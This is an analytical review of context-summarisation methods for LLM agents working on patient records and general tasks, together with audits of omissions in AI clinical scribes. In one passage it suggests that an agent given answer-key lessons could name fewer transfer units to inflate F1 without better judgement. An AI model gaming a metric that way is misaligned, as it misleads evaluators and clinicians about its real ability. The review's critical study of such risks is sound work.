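ReSum helped the three Qwen3 models a little, made no difference to GPT-5-mini and lowered Grok's score by 0.026. Liao and colleagues conclude that for strong models, the information lost in forward-only summaries outweighs the benefits. But only Grok's result supports this conclusion, and about 60% of its decline came from the laboratory test task, where its F1 fell from 0.186 to 0.088. Its score for diagnoses stayed at 0.38. The answers to the laboratory task are long lists, so the summaries may have dropped the names of tests that the agent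 had already looked up, which would be a real loss but a different one from forgetting a clinical finding.

Liao and colleagues may also have tested ReSum in a weaker form. They treat it as RetroSum with both rereading parts switched off, which implies that the agent's own model wrote the summaries at fixed intervals. The original ReSum summarises only when the context window is almost full, and Wu and colleagues found that it helped little when a general 30-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. A forward-only method with a better summariser might have come closer to RetroSum's performance.

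Without experience, RetroSum beat ReSum on all five models, by 0.013 to 0.037. Its advantage over ReAct was 0.037 on the smallest model but only about 0.01 on GPT-5-mini and Grok. Liao and colleagues tested the statistical significance of RetroSum's gains only against ReSum, so those two small gains over ReAct may be due to chance. For diagnoses, GPT-5-mini did best without summaries. It scored 0.427 with ReAct, 0.402 with RetroSum and 0.413 with RetroSum and experience.

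With Qwen3-30B on the rare cases, rereading made almost no difference. ReSum averaged 0.149 and RetroSum without experience 0.151. On MIMIC-III, the average rose from 0.120 to 0.151, but more than 60% of that gain came from the transfers task, where listing every unit does almost as well.

### Which part of RetroSum helps

Liao and colleagues also tested the two uses of the full history separately, again with Qwen3-30B. In one version, the agent kept the full history but the summariser worked forwards without rereading it. In the other, the summariser reread everything but the agent saw only the summary and the newest steps.

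| Version | Average of six tasks | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (ReSum) | 0.164 | 0.175 |
| Only the summariser rereads | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| Only the agent keeps the full history | 0.188 | 0.226 |
| Both (RetroSum) | 0.196 | 0.237 |

The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the two separate gains (0.032 against 0.040), although Liao and colleagues describe it as synergistic. For diagnoses, letting the agent keep the history raised F1 by 0.05, while only letting the summariser reread it brought no improvement. Most of RetroSum's benefit for diagnosis therefore came from keeping the history. Rewriting the summary in light of later findings, the idea that gives the method its name, contributed much less, at least with this model and a summary every ten steps.

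The rereading summariser may contribute more when summaries are further apart. In another test on diagnoses, Liao and colleagues varied the interval between summaries from 1 to 30 steps. Up to five steps, the agent's access to the full history mattered most. From 15 steps upwards, the rereading summariser had the larger effect. This makes sense because an agent that relies on summaries sees very little original text when a new summary replaces it every few steps. At long intervals, the agent sees more of the recent steps and needs the summary mainly to preserve the distant ones. RetroSum with both parts did better than ReSum at every interval.

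### What the experience memory adds

Lessons from past cases raised RetroSum's average by 0.016 to 0.065. This gain was larger than the gain from replacing ReSum with RetroSum on three of the five models, including Qwen3-235B, where it was four times as large.

The comparison with ReSum and ReAct becomes unfair at this point because neither had access to the labelled examples. Liao and colleagues also compare RetroSum with ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from past runs but does not summarise the current one. On Qwen3-Next-80B, ReasoningBank scored 0.234, better than RetroSum without experience (0.213) and close to RetroSum with it (0.243). On Qwen3-30B, ReasoningBank scored only 0.140, less than the plain loop. No version combines ReSum with the lessons that RetroSum received, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on keeping the full history.

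The agent may also learn as much about the answer key as about medicine from the lessons. Qwen3-235B's score for transfers rose from 0.099 to 0.234 with experience. An agent that has seen the answers to 100 such cases could learn to name fewer units than the instructions ask for, which would raise its F1 without improving its judgement about where patients should go.

Some of the lessons that Liao and colleagues published as examples are plainly wrong:

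- One advises the agent to classify barbiturate dependence under "Alcohol-related disorders", because the similarity search gave that category the highest score.
- Another describes the ICD-10 code F17200 as cocaine-related, when it stands for nicotine dependence.
- A lesson for the summariser gives 70 to 100 mg/dL as the reference range for alcohol in the blood. That is the usual range for fasting glucose, and a sober person's alcohol level is close to zero.

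The published examples all come from a single case, so they are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. But they show that the model can draw false medical conclusions from a correct answer key, and that the software then stores them for use with other patients. A hospital that used this method would need someone to check the stored lessons.

Liao and colleagues took the 100 examples per task from the common cases in MIMIC-IV. They call these training examples but do not describe how they kept those patients separate from the test patients. If some patients appear in both sets, the scores with experience would be too high.

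### Turns, tokens and a smaller context window

On diagnosis tasks with Qwen3-30B, RetroSum's runs most often took 20 to 40 turns, while ReSum's often used all 100. Liao and colleagues think that ReSum's agent keeps searching for information that its summaries have lost. This is plausible, but agents that don't use summaries also reach the turn limit. With ReasoningBank, one of the weaker models reached it in nearly 500 of the 528 diagnosis cases.

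RetroSum's agent used 0.42 million input tokens per case on average, compared with 0.70 million for ReSum and 2.06 million for ReAct. RetroSum adds text to the history, but it can still use fewer tokens by finishing in fewer steps, because the software resends the history at every step. Total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes half as many steps uses about a quarter of the tokens. The times differed much less, at 133 seconds per case with RetroSum, 142 with ReSum and 159 with ReAct.

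Liao and colleagues then reduced the context window in stages from 64,000 tokens to 8,000. ReAct and ReSum got clearly worse at diagnosis, while RetroSum's scores stayed high even at 8,000. They attribute this to the agent's ability to preserve its complete reasoning whatever the window size.

This seems wrong, because the full history would not fit. With the normal window, 0.42 million tokens over 20 to 40 turns is an average of 10,000 to 21,000 tokens per turn. In one published log, a single blood test query returned more than 16,000 characters, which could fill half or more of an 8,000-token window.

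The software must therefore have cut something in this test, and Liao and colleagues do not explain what. The agent may have seen a shortened history while the summariser could still read all of it. That would be a useful result, because it would mean that a good summary can replace most of the original steps, but it would also weaken their argument that the agent needs the full history. Alternatively, the summariser may also have been limited to 8,000 tokens, in which case it could not have reread a long history and the method would have been much closer to ReSum.

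The summariser's prompt adds to the uncertainty. As printed, it has places for the question and the recent history, but none for the distant history or the previous summary. The software may supply these another way, for instance by appending the prompt to the whole conversation.

### The two headline claims

In their abstract, Liao and colleagues claim performance gains of up to 29.16% and up to 92.3% fewer errors. Both figures need some context.

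The 29.16% is a relative gain. On Qwen3-30B, the smallest model, F1 rose from 0.1639 with ReSum to 0.2117 with RetroSum and experience, an absolute difference of 0.048. The same comparison on Qwen3-235B gives a larger relative gain, about 50%. The results without experience, which relies on labelled examples, are the fairest measure of the effect of keeping and rereading the history. Those gains range from 6 to 19% over ReSum, with 19% on Qwen3-30B, and from 4 to 23% over ReAct. The gains over ReAct are smallest on the two strongest models.

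On the diagnosis task, RetroSum plus experience made 92.3% fewer operational errors, such as loops and invalid tool calls, than ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank is easy to beat there, at least on Qwen3-30B, where its F1 for diagnoses was 0.04, less than half that of ReAct. The 92.3% figure does not measure clinical mistakes or compare RetroSum with ReSum.

### Whether lost facts explain the difference

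Liao and colleagues describe the information loss in forward-only summaries as critical, but they infer this loss from scores. They do not report which facts the summaries omitted or how often a missing fact led to a wrong answer. ReSum's agent may have done worse because its summaries omitted a patient's platelet count, or because they omitted a column name or the exact wording of a permitted answer. The paper's error analysis somewhat supports the second explanation, since ReSum remained prone to tool-use errors.

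The lessons for the summariser could have provided better evidence. To produce them, the model receives the original run, the summaries and the correct answer, and has to identify important facts that the summaries omitted or distorted. With 100 examples for each of six tasks, this should have produced hundreds of comparisons, but Liao and colleagues publish only one and give no overall count. Clinicians would need to check such a count, given the mistakes in the published example, but it would have addressed the question directly.

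The one full run published with RetroSum does not show rereading either. In it, the agent diagnosed a man whose cancer had spread to his liver. The agent spent the first nine steps planning and reading descriptions of the tables, then wrote its only summary at step 10, before it had seen any of the patient's data. That summary is a plan of what to look up. The agent answered at step 20 without writing another, so it never revisited an earlier finding in a summary.

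This patient resembles the invented heparin case. His platelets were low, the team had stopped his heparin, and he had a clot in the large vein that carries blood to the heart. But the scan report described the clot as stable, and the discharge summary gave the low platelets and the risk of bleeding as the reasons for stopping heparin, so nothing suggests that anyone missed a reaction to the drug. The agent submitted "Coagulation and hemorrhagic disorders", which matched the key. A low platelet count from almost any cause would probably fit that category, so an agent could get full credit without recognising a reaction to heparin. AgentEHR's diagnosis scores may therefore not reflect some of the latent correlations that RetroSum is supposed to preserve.

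### Leaving out what is uncertain

RetroSum's summary prompt is almost word for word the one that Wu and colleagues wrote for web search. The summariser must not make inferences and may include only information that is certain and clearly stated: "If information is missing or unclear, do NOT include it in your summary."

This precaution makes sense for web search, because a guess in one summary can look like a fact in the next. But much of the important information in a hospital is uncertain. Doctors write "possible pneumonia" or "concern for pulmonary embolism, CT pending" and choose the next test accordingly. A summariser could count the doctor's concern as a fact and keep it, since the note clearly states it. Or it could follow the prompt literally and drop the line because the diagnosis is unconfirmed. The agent would then lose the suspicion and its reason to look for the scan.

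The ban on inferences also conflicts with the purpose of rereading. In the heparin case, the most useful summary at step 20 would be "platelets have halved on heparin and there is a new clot, so consider heparin-induced thrombocytopenia". The prompt lets the summariser list the two findings but not connect them. Listing both is better than losing one, but it leaves the agent to make the connection.

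Wu and colleagues also chose not to ask the summariser to list missing information, because they worried that this would trap the agent in repeated checks. They found that it often mentioned gaps anyway. It is unclear whether smaller general models would do the same with patient records, where a missing result can be as important as an abnormal one.

The summariser can receive contradictory instructions when experience is added. One of the published lessons requires it to infer related conditions from a patient's history of substance use, which the main prompt forbids. Liao and colleagues did not test other prompts, so the effect of this prompt on the scores is unknown.

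A prompt for clinical use could ask the summariser to keep each suspected diagnosis with its status and the evidence for and against it. However, a suspicion could then stay in the summary after a test has ruled it out, much as outdated statements survive in copied notes. A summariser that rereads the history could correct this when it reaches the test result. If the summary leaves out a suspicion, an agent using RetroSum can still read the original note as long as it fits in the context window, while an agent using ReSum would have to find the note again.

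## Experiments on history summarisation in general-purpose agents

Several experiments from 2026 examine more directly what summaries lose and how the loss affects the agent, which the AgentEHR scores do not show. They keep the task and the agent the same and change how much of its history the agent sees. The tasks are web search, programming and office work, not clinical work. The findings therefore apply to patient records only if models lose the same kinds of information when they summarise medical text and the agent depends on its history to a similar degree. The second condition is likely to hold for an agent that only proposes diagnoses, because the diagnoses it suspects or has ruled out are recorded only in its history.

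### Finishing a task from a summary

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, interrupted successful runs and tested whether the agent could finish from a summary. Developers of general-purpose agents call this kind of summarisation compaction. The 200 tasks consist of 79 searches for obscure facts on the web, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. The test works as follows:

1. An agent attempts each task three times with its full history. The researchers keep only tasks that it solves every time.
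2. They choose one successful run and cut it after 25, 50 or 75% of its steps.
3. One of twelve models summarises everything before the cut in about a tenth of the original length.
4. The agent receives the instruction and the summary, and continues with the files and tools as they were at the cut. It may take only as many further actions as the successful run needed.

The same agent finishes every task of a given type (Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding, GPT-5.5 Codex for office work), so the results compare the twelve models only as summarisers. The table shows the percentage of continuations that completed the task.

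| Summariser | Search | Coding | Office | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
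| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |

Summarising probably does less damage than the fall from 100% to an average of 56.7% suggests. The starting figure is 100% because Chen and colleagues selected tasks that the agent had solved three times. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing this filter, but the agent would still fail one new run in ten, even with its full history. Chen and colleagues do not compare the results with those of an agent that continues from the same cut with its full history. Over 90% of the failed continuations ran out of actions, and some might have succeeded with a higher limit.

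The differences between summarisers are more reliable because all twelve ran under the same constraints. The choice of summariser changed the overall result by more than 20 points. The office scores are the least certain because they come from only 25 tasks.

A summary can also improve on the original run. In one search task, the agent had worked through 145 rounds without finding a candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary picked out two search results that the agent had seen but never followed up, and marked the likely answer as unconfirmed. The agent then finished in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run. Only one of the twelve summaries made this connection, but RetroSum's rereading is meant to find connections like it.

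### When the work leaves a trace

Search became harder when the cut came later, while coding became easier. Chen and colleagues explain this by where the agent's progress is stored. A programming agent changes files, and these changes survive even if the summary omits them. What a search agent has learned exists only in its history. To test the explanation, they also ran the agent without any summary:

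| What the agent continues with | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no history or summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search, summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding, edited files only | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding, edited files and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

The coding results support the explanation. At the latest cut, the edited files alone were enough for 72% of the tasks, while an agent that started from the original files and had the same number of actions completed only 16%. At the earliest cut, the summary did not help, perhaps because a tenth of a short history is only about 230 tokens.

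In search, the summary added 26 to 27 points at every cut, so the decline at later cuts does not mean that the summaries became less useful. At those cuts, the agent had more lost work to redo and fewer actions left to redo it.

An agent that diagnoses from a patient record is closer to the search agent. It can reopen the laboratory table, but the table does not show that the agent has already considered and rejected a diagnosis. An agent that enters orders leaves more evidence of what it did, since a later query would return the active order. But the order would not show why the agent chose that drug or which results it was waiting for.

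### Losing track of the task

If summarising harms an agent only by losing facts, it should do little harm when the agent can look everything up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that keep their data throughout a task, where the agent could repeat any query. The same model, MiniMax-M3, acted as agent and summariser.

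The experiments compared keeping the full history with summarising it and with truncating the oldest steps. On 147 development tasks, truncation did as well as summarising or slightly better at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising did clearly better only at the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where it solved 73% of tasks against 42% for truncation. Both methods did worse than the full history at every limit.

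Neither method was consistently better, however. On a separate set of 168 tasks with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, MiniMax-M3 solved 71% with the same summarisation prompt and 64% with truncation, while Kimi-K2.7-Code solved 46% with summaries and 58% with truncation. Both models solved more than 80% with the full history.

Summarising also made the results less consistent. With the full history, MiniMax-M3 solved 94% of the 168 tasks in at least one of two runs and 77% in both. With summaries, these figures fell to 83% and 60%. The share of tasks solved in only one of the two runs rose from 17% to 24%.

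To find out how the agent's behaviour had changed, Min and colleagues looked at the last decision of each run, when the agent should recognise that it has finished. They gave it three versions of the same history and sampled ten next actions for each. At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 45% of samples with the summary, 77% with the truncated history and 67% with the full history. The agent was less likely to recognise that it had finished when given the summary, even though the summary may have listed what it had done.

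Another test measured how strongly recent steps influence the next action. The researchers compared the agent's choices with those it made on the full history, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of actions) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the agent received an older summary followed by the newest steps in their original form, 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarising the new steps removed about 60% of their influence.

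Finally, the researchers let the agent continue from 590 points at which the software had summarised its history, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked or produced an error about 11 more times per 100 continuations than without it. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often from the second action onwards. Similarly, in CompAct-Bench, failed continuations were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work when a summary had omitted an important fact.

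Min and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the agent loses its place in the task, as well as losing facts. But they acknowledge they have not fully separated the possible causes. The summary could omit information, misstate progress, or contain everything the agent needs, but in a form it fails to use. The agent's ability to repeat queries does not rule out omitted information, since it may not notice that a fact is missing.

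In a hospital, losing track of which actions have been taken could be worse than losing a fact. Suppose an agent orders potassium for a patient with a low level, and the next summary says "low potassium, needs replacement". The agent may take this as unfinished work and order a second dose. Repeating a query wastes time, but a second dose of potassium could disturb the patient's heart rhythm.

Min and colleagues' remedy, TRACE, improves the summariser's instructions. At 12 points in training runs, the summariser writes three versions of a summary, and the agent continues from each. The best version is the one that leads to the fewest blocked or repeated actions. A model then compares the best and worst versions and rewrites the summarisation prompt. With the new prompt, MiniMax-M3's success rate on the 168 tasks rose from 71% to 77%, while the full history gave 86%. Kimi-K2.7-Code's success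 rate rose from 46% to 84%, while the full history gave 83%, although the researchers had not tuned the prompt for that model.

Such a large gain suggests that much of the harm came from how the original prompt worked with that model. Tuning a prompt this way may be harder for clinical use, because TRACE learns from visible failures and, as the researchers note, may miss silent errors. For example, an ordering system may reject a misspelled drug name but accept a plausible drug that the patient does not need.

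### Inferences recorded as facts

Summaries can also add content. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summarisation prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 require the summary to include decisions or next steps. The summariser must therefore infer what the agent should do as well as condense what has happened. Its conclusions appear alongside the observed facts, and the agent cannot reliably tell them apart.

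The researchers examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote on AppWorld tasks with the prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. A separate model checked whether each summary entry had a source in the tool results or in the previous summary. It found no source for 18% of the 26,881 entries. The share without a source was 3% for names and numbers, but 68% for open tasks and 86% for pending user requests.

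These figures are upper limits because the checking model tended to miss sources. The 86% also needs careful interpretation because the user's own instruction did not count as a source, so even a correct restatement of it was "unsupported". Unsupported entries were still correct 90.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% for supported ones.

The errors that did occur could be serious. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary reduced this to sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found. In another, the user asked for a copy of a habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary turned this into a decision to leave out the line about meditation, but the correct action was to change the answer to "no".

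Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the action followed a specific entry in a summary. No tool result supported 22 of these entries, and tool results contradicted another three. Language models did the tracing, and agents presumably follow summary entries in successful runs too, so the count alone does not prove that the entries caused the failures.

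Removing such entries and measuring the effect gives better evidence. In source-judged compaction, the software splits each new summary into entries and retrieves the tool results most relevant to them. A judge model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. It repeats this check at every summary because the summariser adds about four new or repeated unsupported decisions and tasks each time.

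The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3). OfficeBench tasks involve working with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Truncation | Summary | Filtered summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 45.2 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 54.7 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
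| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The filter improved all four results, by 2.1 to 8.9 points. The smallest gain was two tasks out of 95, and the average success rate in that setting fell by one point. On AppWorld, the filter recovered about 60% of the loss from summarising for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for MiniMax-M3. Using the summariser itself as the judge gave worse results than no filter in three of the four settings.

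For patient records, the filter's main weakness is that it checks whether an entry has a source but not whether the entry is true. It would keep an outdated statement copied into a progress note from the day before. It might also delete "consider a reaction to heparin" as an unsupported plan, although the entry would have a source if it included the falling platelet count. RetroSum's ban on inferences has the same drawback. Min and Chen did not test labelling inferences instead of deleting them.

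The reverse error, in which a summary presents an open question as settled, was common in CompAct-Bench. It appeared in 46% of the failed continuations that ran out of actions and 57% of those that ended early. A clinical equivalent would be a summary that changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", leaving the agent no reason to look for the chest X-ray.

### Checking a summary against the next steps

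Slipstream, by a different group, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University, tests a summary before the agent relies on it. While the summariser works, the agent continues for a few steps with its full history. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts the agent used in those steps and supports the same plan. If the summary fails either check, the software repairs it.

Compared with ordinary summarising, this raised the success rate of two open models by 2.6 to 8.8 points on software repairs and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web searches. Letting the agent continue without checking the summary saved time but hardly changed the success rate on software repairs, so the gain there came from the check.

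The researchers attribute about 90% of the failures they observed to omissions, which seems to conflict with Min and Chen's finding that most failures followed unsupported entries. The tasks may explain much of the difference. In AppWorld, an agent can often recover a missing fact with one call, so false instructions are the more serious problem. An agent searching the web may need many steps to find a lost clue again. The Princeton group also used smaller models, which may omit more.

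Slipstream's check covers only two to four steps on average. This was enough to catch most errors in the tests, because at least 88% of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour first did so within three steps. In the heparin case, the agent does not need the platelet count until it finds the clot, seven steps after the summary, so the check would probably accept a summary that omits the count. Information that becomes relevant only later, as the count does here, may be more common in patient records than in software repairs.

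### Letting the agent choose when to summarise

Most systems summarise when the history reaches a fixed length, even if the agent is partway through a line of reasoning. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead ask the agent at regular intervals whether to summarise. Under written criteria, the agent should summarise when it has answered part of the question or is close to a solution, and wait when it is stuck or halfway through an argument.

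The method did better than summarising at a fixed length with all three search agents tested:

| Agent | No summaries | Fixed length | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

When GLM-4.7-Flash had to decide when to summarise without the criteria, its score fell to 41.0%, about the same as with a fixed length. Models of this kind evidently cannot identify when summarising is safe without such criteria. Li and colleagues tested only open models and suggest that the strongest commercial ones may need less guidance.

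Even fixed-length summaries beat the full history here, the opposite of the AppWorld result, probably because the search tasks were longer. Full histories on AppWorld peaked at about 13,000 tokens on average, which the models could handle easily. The search agents accumulated far more, including many dead ends, and a run without summaries had to stop when its context window was full. These results give little reason to summarise a patient's history if all of it fits comfortably in the window.

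Good moments to summarise may also be harder to recognise in clinical work, because a later finding can reopen a question that seemed answered, as the clot does in the heparin case.

### Removing blocks instead of summarising

The agent in *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) divides its work into labelled blocks as it goes, without a separate summariser. It gathers information in exploratory blocks and changes something, such as a file, in action blocks. When it starts an action block, it names the exploratory blocks that the action depends on.

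If the history becomes too long, fixed rules remove the oldest completed action blocks first, because their effects remain in the files. The rules strip an exploratory block only after removing every action that depended on it. They do this in stages, starting with the agent's reasoning and long search results. They never remove the user's messages.

Semenov and Dorofeev report that one agent completed 89 tasks in a single session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a separate session for each task. This is weaker evidence that accuracy would hold over a single long case such as a patient's record, because a new task may need little from the ones before it, and a record is not divided into separate tasks.

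The method also relies on the agent to label its blocks and their connections correctly. In the heparin case, the agent would have to link the treatment for the clot to the block with the platelet counts, which it would do only if it had already noticed the connection. An agent that only reads a record has no action blocks to remove, so the rules would soon start cutting the evidence itself. An exploratory block is eventually reduced to a short description that the agent wrote when it closed the block. The agent would have described the blood counts before it found the clot, and the description could leave out the falling platelets, just as a forward-only summary would.

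## What AI summaries of patient records and consultations leave out

The experiments on general-purpose agents measured whether an agent could still finish its task, and few traced individual facts. In research on clinical summaries, by contrast, reviewers compare a summary with its source and count what is missing, but usually nobody acts on the summary afterwards. These summaries are written for clinicians. Many come from AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and others condense notes already in the record.

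### Omissions and invented statements

Most published audits find that models leave facts out more often than they invent them. Two of these audits tested commercial scribes on simulated consultations. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight acted consultations to seven products and compared the notes with checked transcripts. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents tested two products by reading out scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits, then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes.

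Two other audits started from written records. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarized the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits, and two emergency medicine residents checked each summary. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from a tool built into the Epic record system.

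| Audit | What the figures count | Omissions | Invented or added statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | Share of all errors | 84% | 8% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Share of 66 errors | 83% | 4% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | Share of 61 errors | 54% | 11% |
| Williams and colleagues | Share of summaries with at least one | 47% | 42% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Number of comments | 46 | 5 |

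The difference is smallest in the emergency summaries, but the figure for invented statements there is probably too high. In 15 of 48 cases, GPT-4 filled in words that the hospital had removed to protect patients' identities, which would not happen with the original notes.

The Epic tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, so it never read some notes and its summaries left out facts that were in them. The summaries also left out facts from notes the tool had read. One did not mention that doctors were evaluating the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes.

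In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, omissions were less common than wrong statements or additions. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had a language model search the 565 notes for errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important candidate errors. Of these, 618 survived, and 31% of the notes contained at least one. Wrong statements made up 33% of the surviving errors, additions 29% and omissions 23%.

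The strict review probably explains much of this. When the researchers gave one of the reviewing models a lenient instruction for a sample of the notes, the share of candidates it accepted rose from 9% to 79%. Omissions are also easier to dismiss, since a reviewer can say that the fact appears elsewhere in the note or was too minor to record. Only 6% of the candidate omissions survived review, compared with 25% of the candidate fabrications. The share of errors that are omissions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what standard the reviewers applied. Even under the strict standard, 15% of the notes had a confirmed omission.

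How much a summary omits also depends on the type of document. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that recorded medication histories from video made 36 wrong entries and only 10 omissions in 2,160 data points. A medication history has expected items, such as the name and strength of each drug, so a gap is easier to spot than in free text.

### How serious the omissions are

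Most omissions are minor, but there are so many that they can still account for most of the serious errors. Four doctors rated each error found by Draper and colleagues from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Only 5% of omissions had an average rating of 4 or more, compared with 19% of invented statements, but omissions made up 60% of all errors rated that high.

An experienced physician rated the errors in the emergency summaries for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and invented statements 0.42, both between no harm and mild distress or inconvenience. Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the emergency response for a suspected stroke, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement. The worst error, at 6, was an invented statement that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke,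 when the diagnosis was migraine.

The largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit concerned allergies and medication. Some notes recorded no allergy status even though the doctor had asked about it and prescribed a drug. One product often left out the working diagnosis. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. An agent given such a summary would lack the reason for the advice and might not detect that a later result contradicted the diagnosis.

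All these grades are judgements about what an error could cause. None of the audits followed patients to see whether an omission harmed them.

### Clinicians' own summaries are incomplete

Clinicians leave facts out too, so a perfect summary is not a realistic standard for AI. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases. One strength of the AI summaries in those cases was that they did not omit important information. The raters also found a significant omission in one of the clinicians' summaries.

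This makes it hard to use a clinician's note as the reference standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the scribe audit, compared 98 reference notes from two public datasets with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. In the first dataset, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts.

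An omission rate of 100% partly reflects a strict standard, since even a good note leaves out some of what the patient said. But if an AI note is scored against a reference note that omits a drug allergy, it loses no points for omitting the allergy too, and if it records the allergy, it may appear to have invented it.

### OmitEHR: learning importance from older summaries

An automatic check for omissions has to decide which facts belong in the summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, learn this from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. They use the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells the story of the stay. The method works as follows:

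1. The software splits all the other notes from 5,000 hospital admissions into 2.9 million sentences.
2. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence with the hospital course that the clinician wrote. It assigns 2 if the hospital course states the same fact, 1 if the sentence supports a statement there but adds detail, and 0 if it does neither.
3. A much smaller model learns to predict which sentences get a 1 or a 2. Its output for a sentence is called the salience, an estimate of the probability that a clinician would include the content.
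4. For a new AI summary, the software selects the 100 most salient sentences in the patient's notes. A language model checks each of them against the summary on the same scale of 0 to 2.

The candidate omissions are the selected sentences that score 0. If *S* is the set of sentences in the notes and *c*(*s*, *B*) is the score of sentence *s* against the summary *B*, then

candidates = {*s* ∈ Top100(*S*) : *c*(*s*, *B*) = 0}

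To test the method, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 admissions. They compared the method with a full language-model pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary without knowing which method had produced them.

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Full language-model pipeline |
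|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

The clinicians disagreed about 28% of OmitEHR's candidates, so the figure of 5.64 depends on a generous count. It may also count the same missing fact more than once, because the software removes only identical sentences and hospital notes often repeat a fact in different words. Each candidate came with a short explanation by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians. They saw no control sentences (ones already in the summary or clearly unimportant) to test how readily they confirmed a candidate.

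Screening one summary took about 20 seconds and cost $0.13 in the version that the clinicians reviewed. With a cheaper model for the last step, it cost $0.03. Rating every sentence with a language model cost about six times as much. OmitEHR's language-model cost stays roughly the same for longer records because the model checks a fixed number of sentences.

That fixed number also limits what the method can find, because the software checks only the top 100 sentences, which contained about 52% of those GPT-5-mini had labelled 1 or 2. The clinicians did not search the full records for further omissions, so the study measured how many flagged sentences were real omissions but not how many omissions the method missed.

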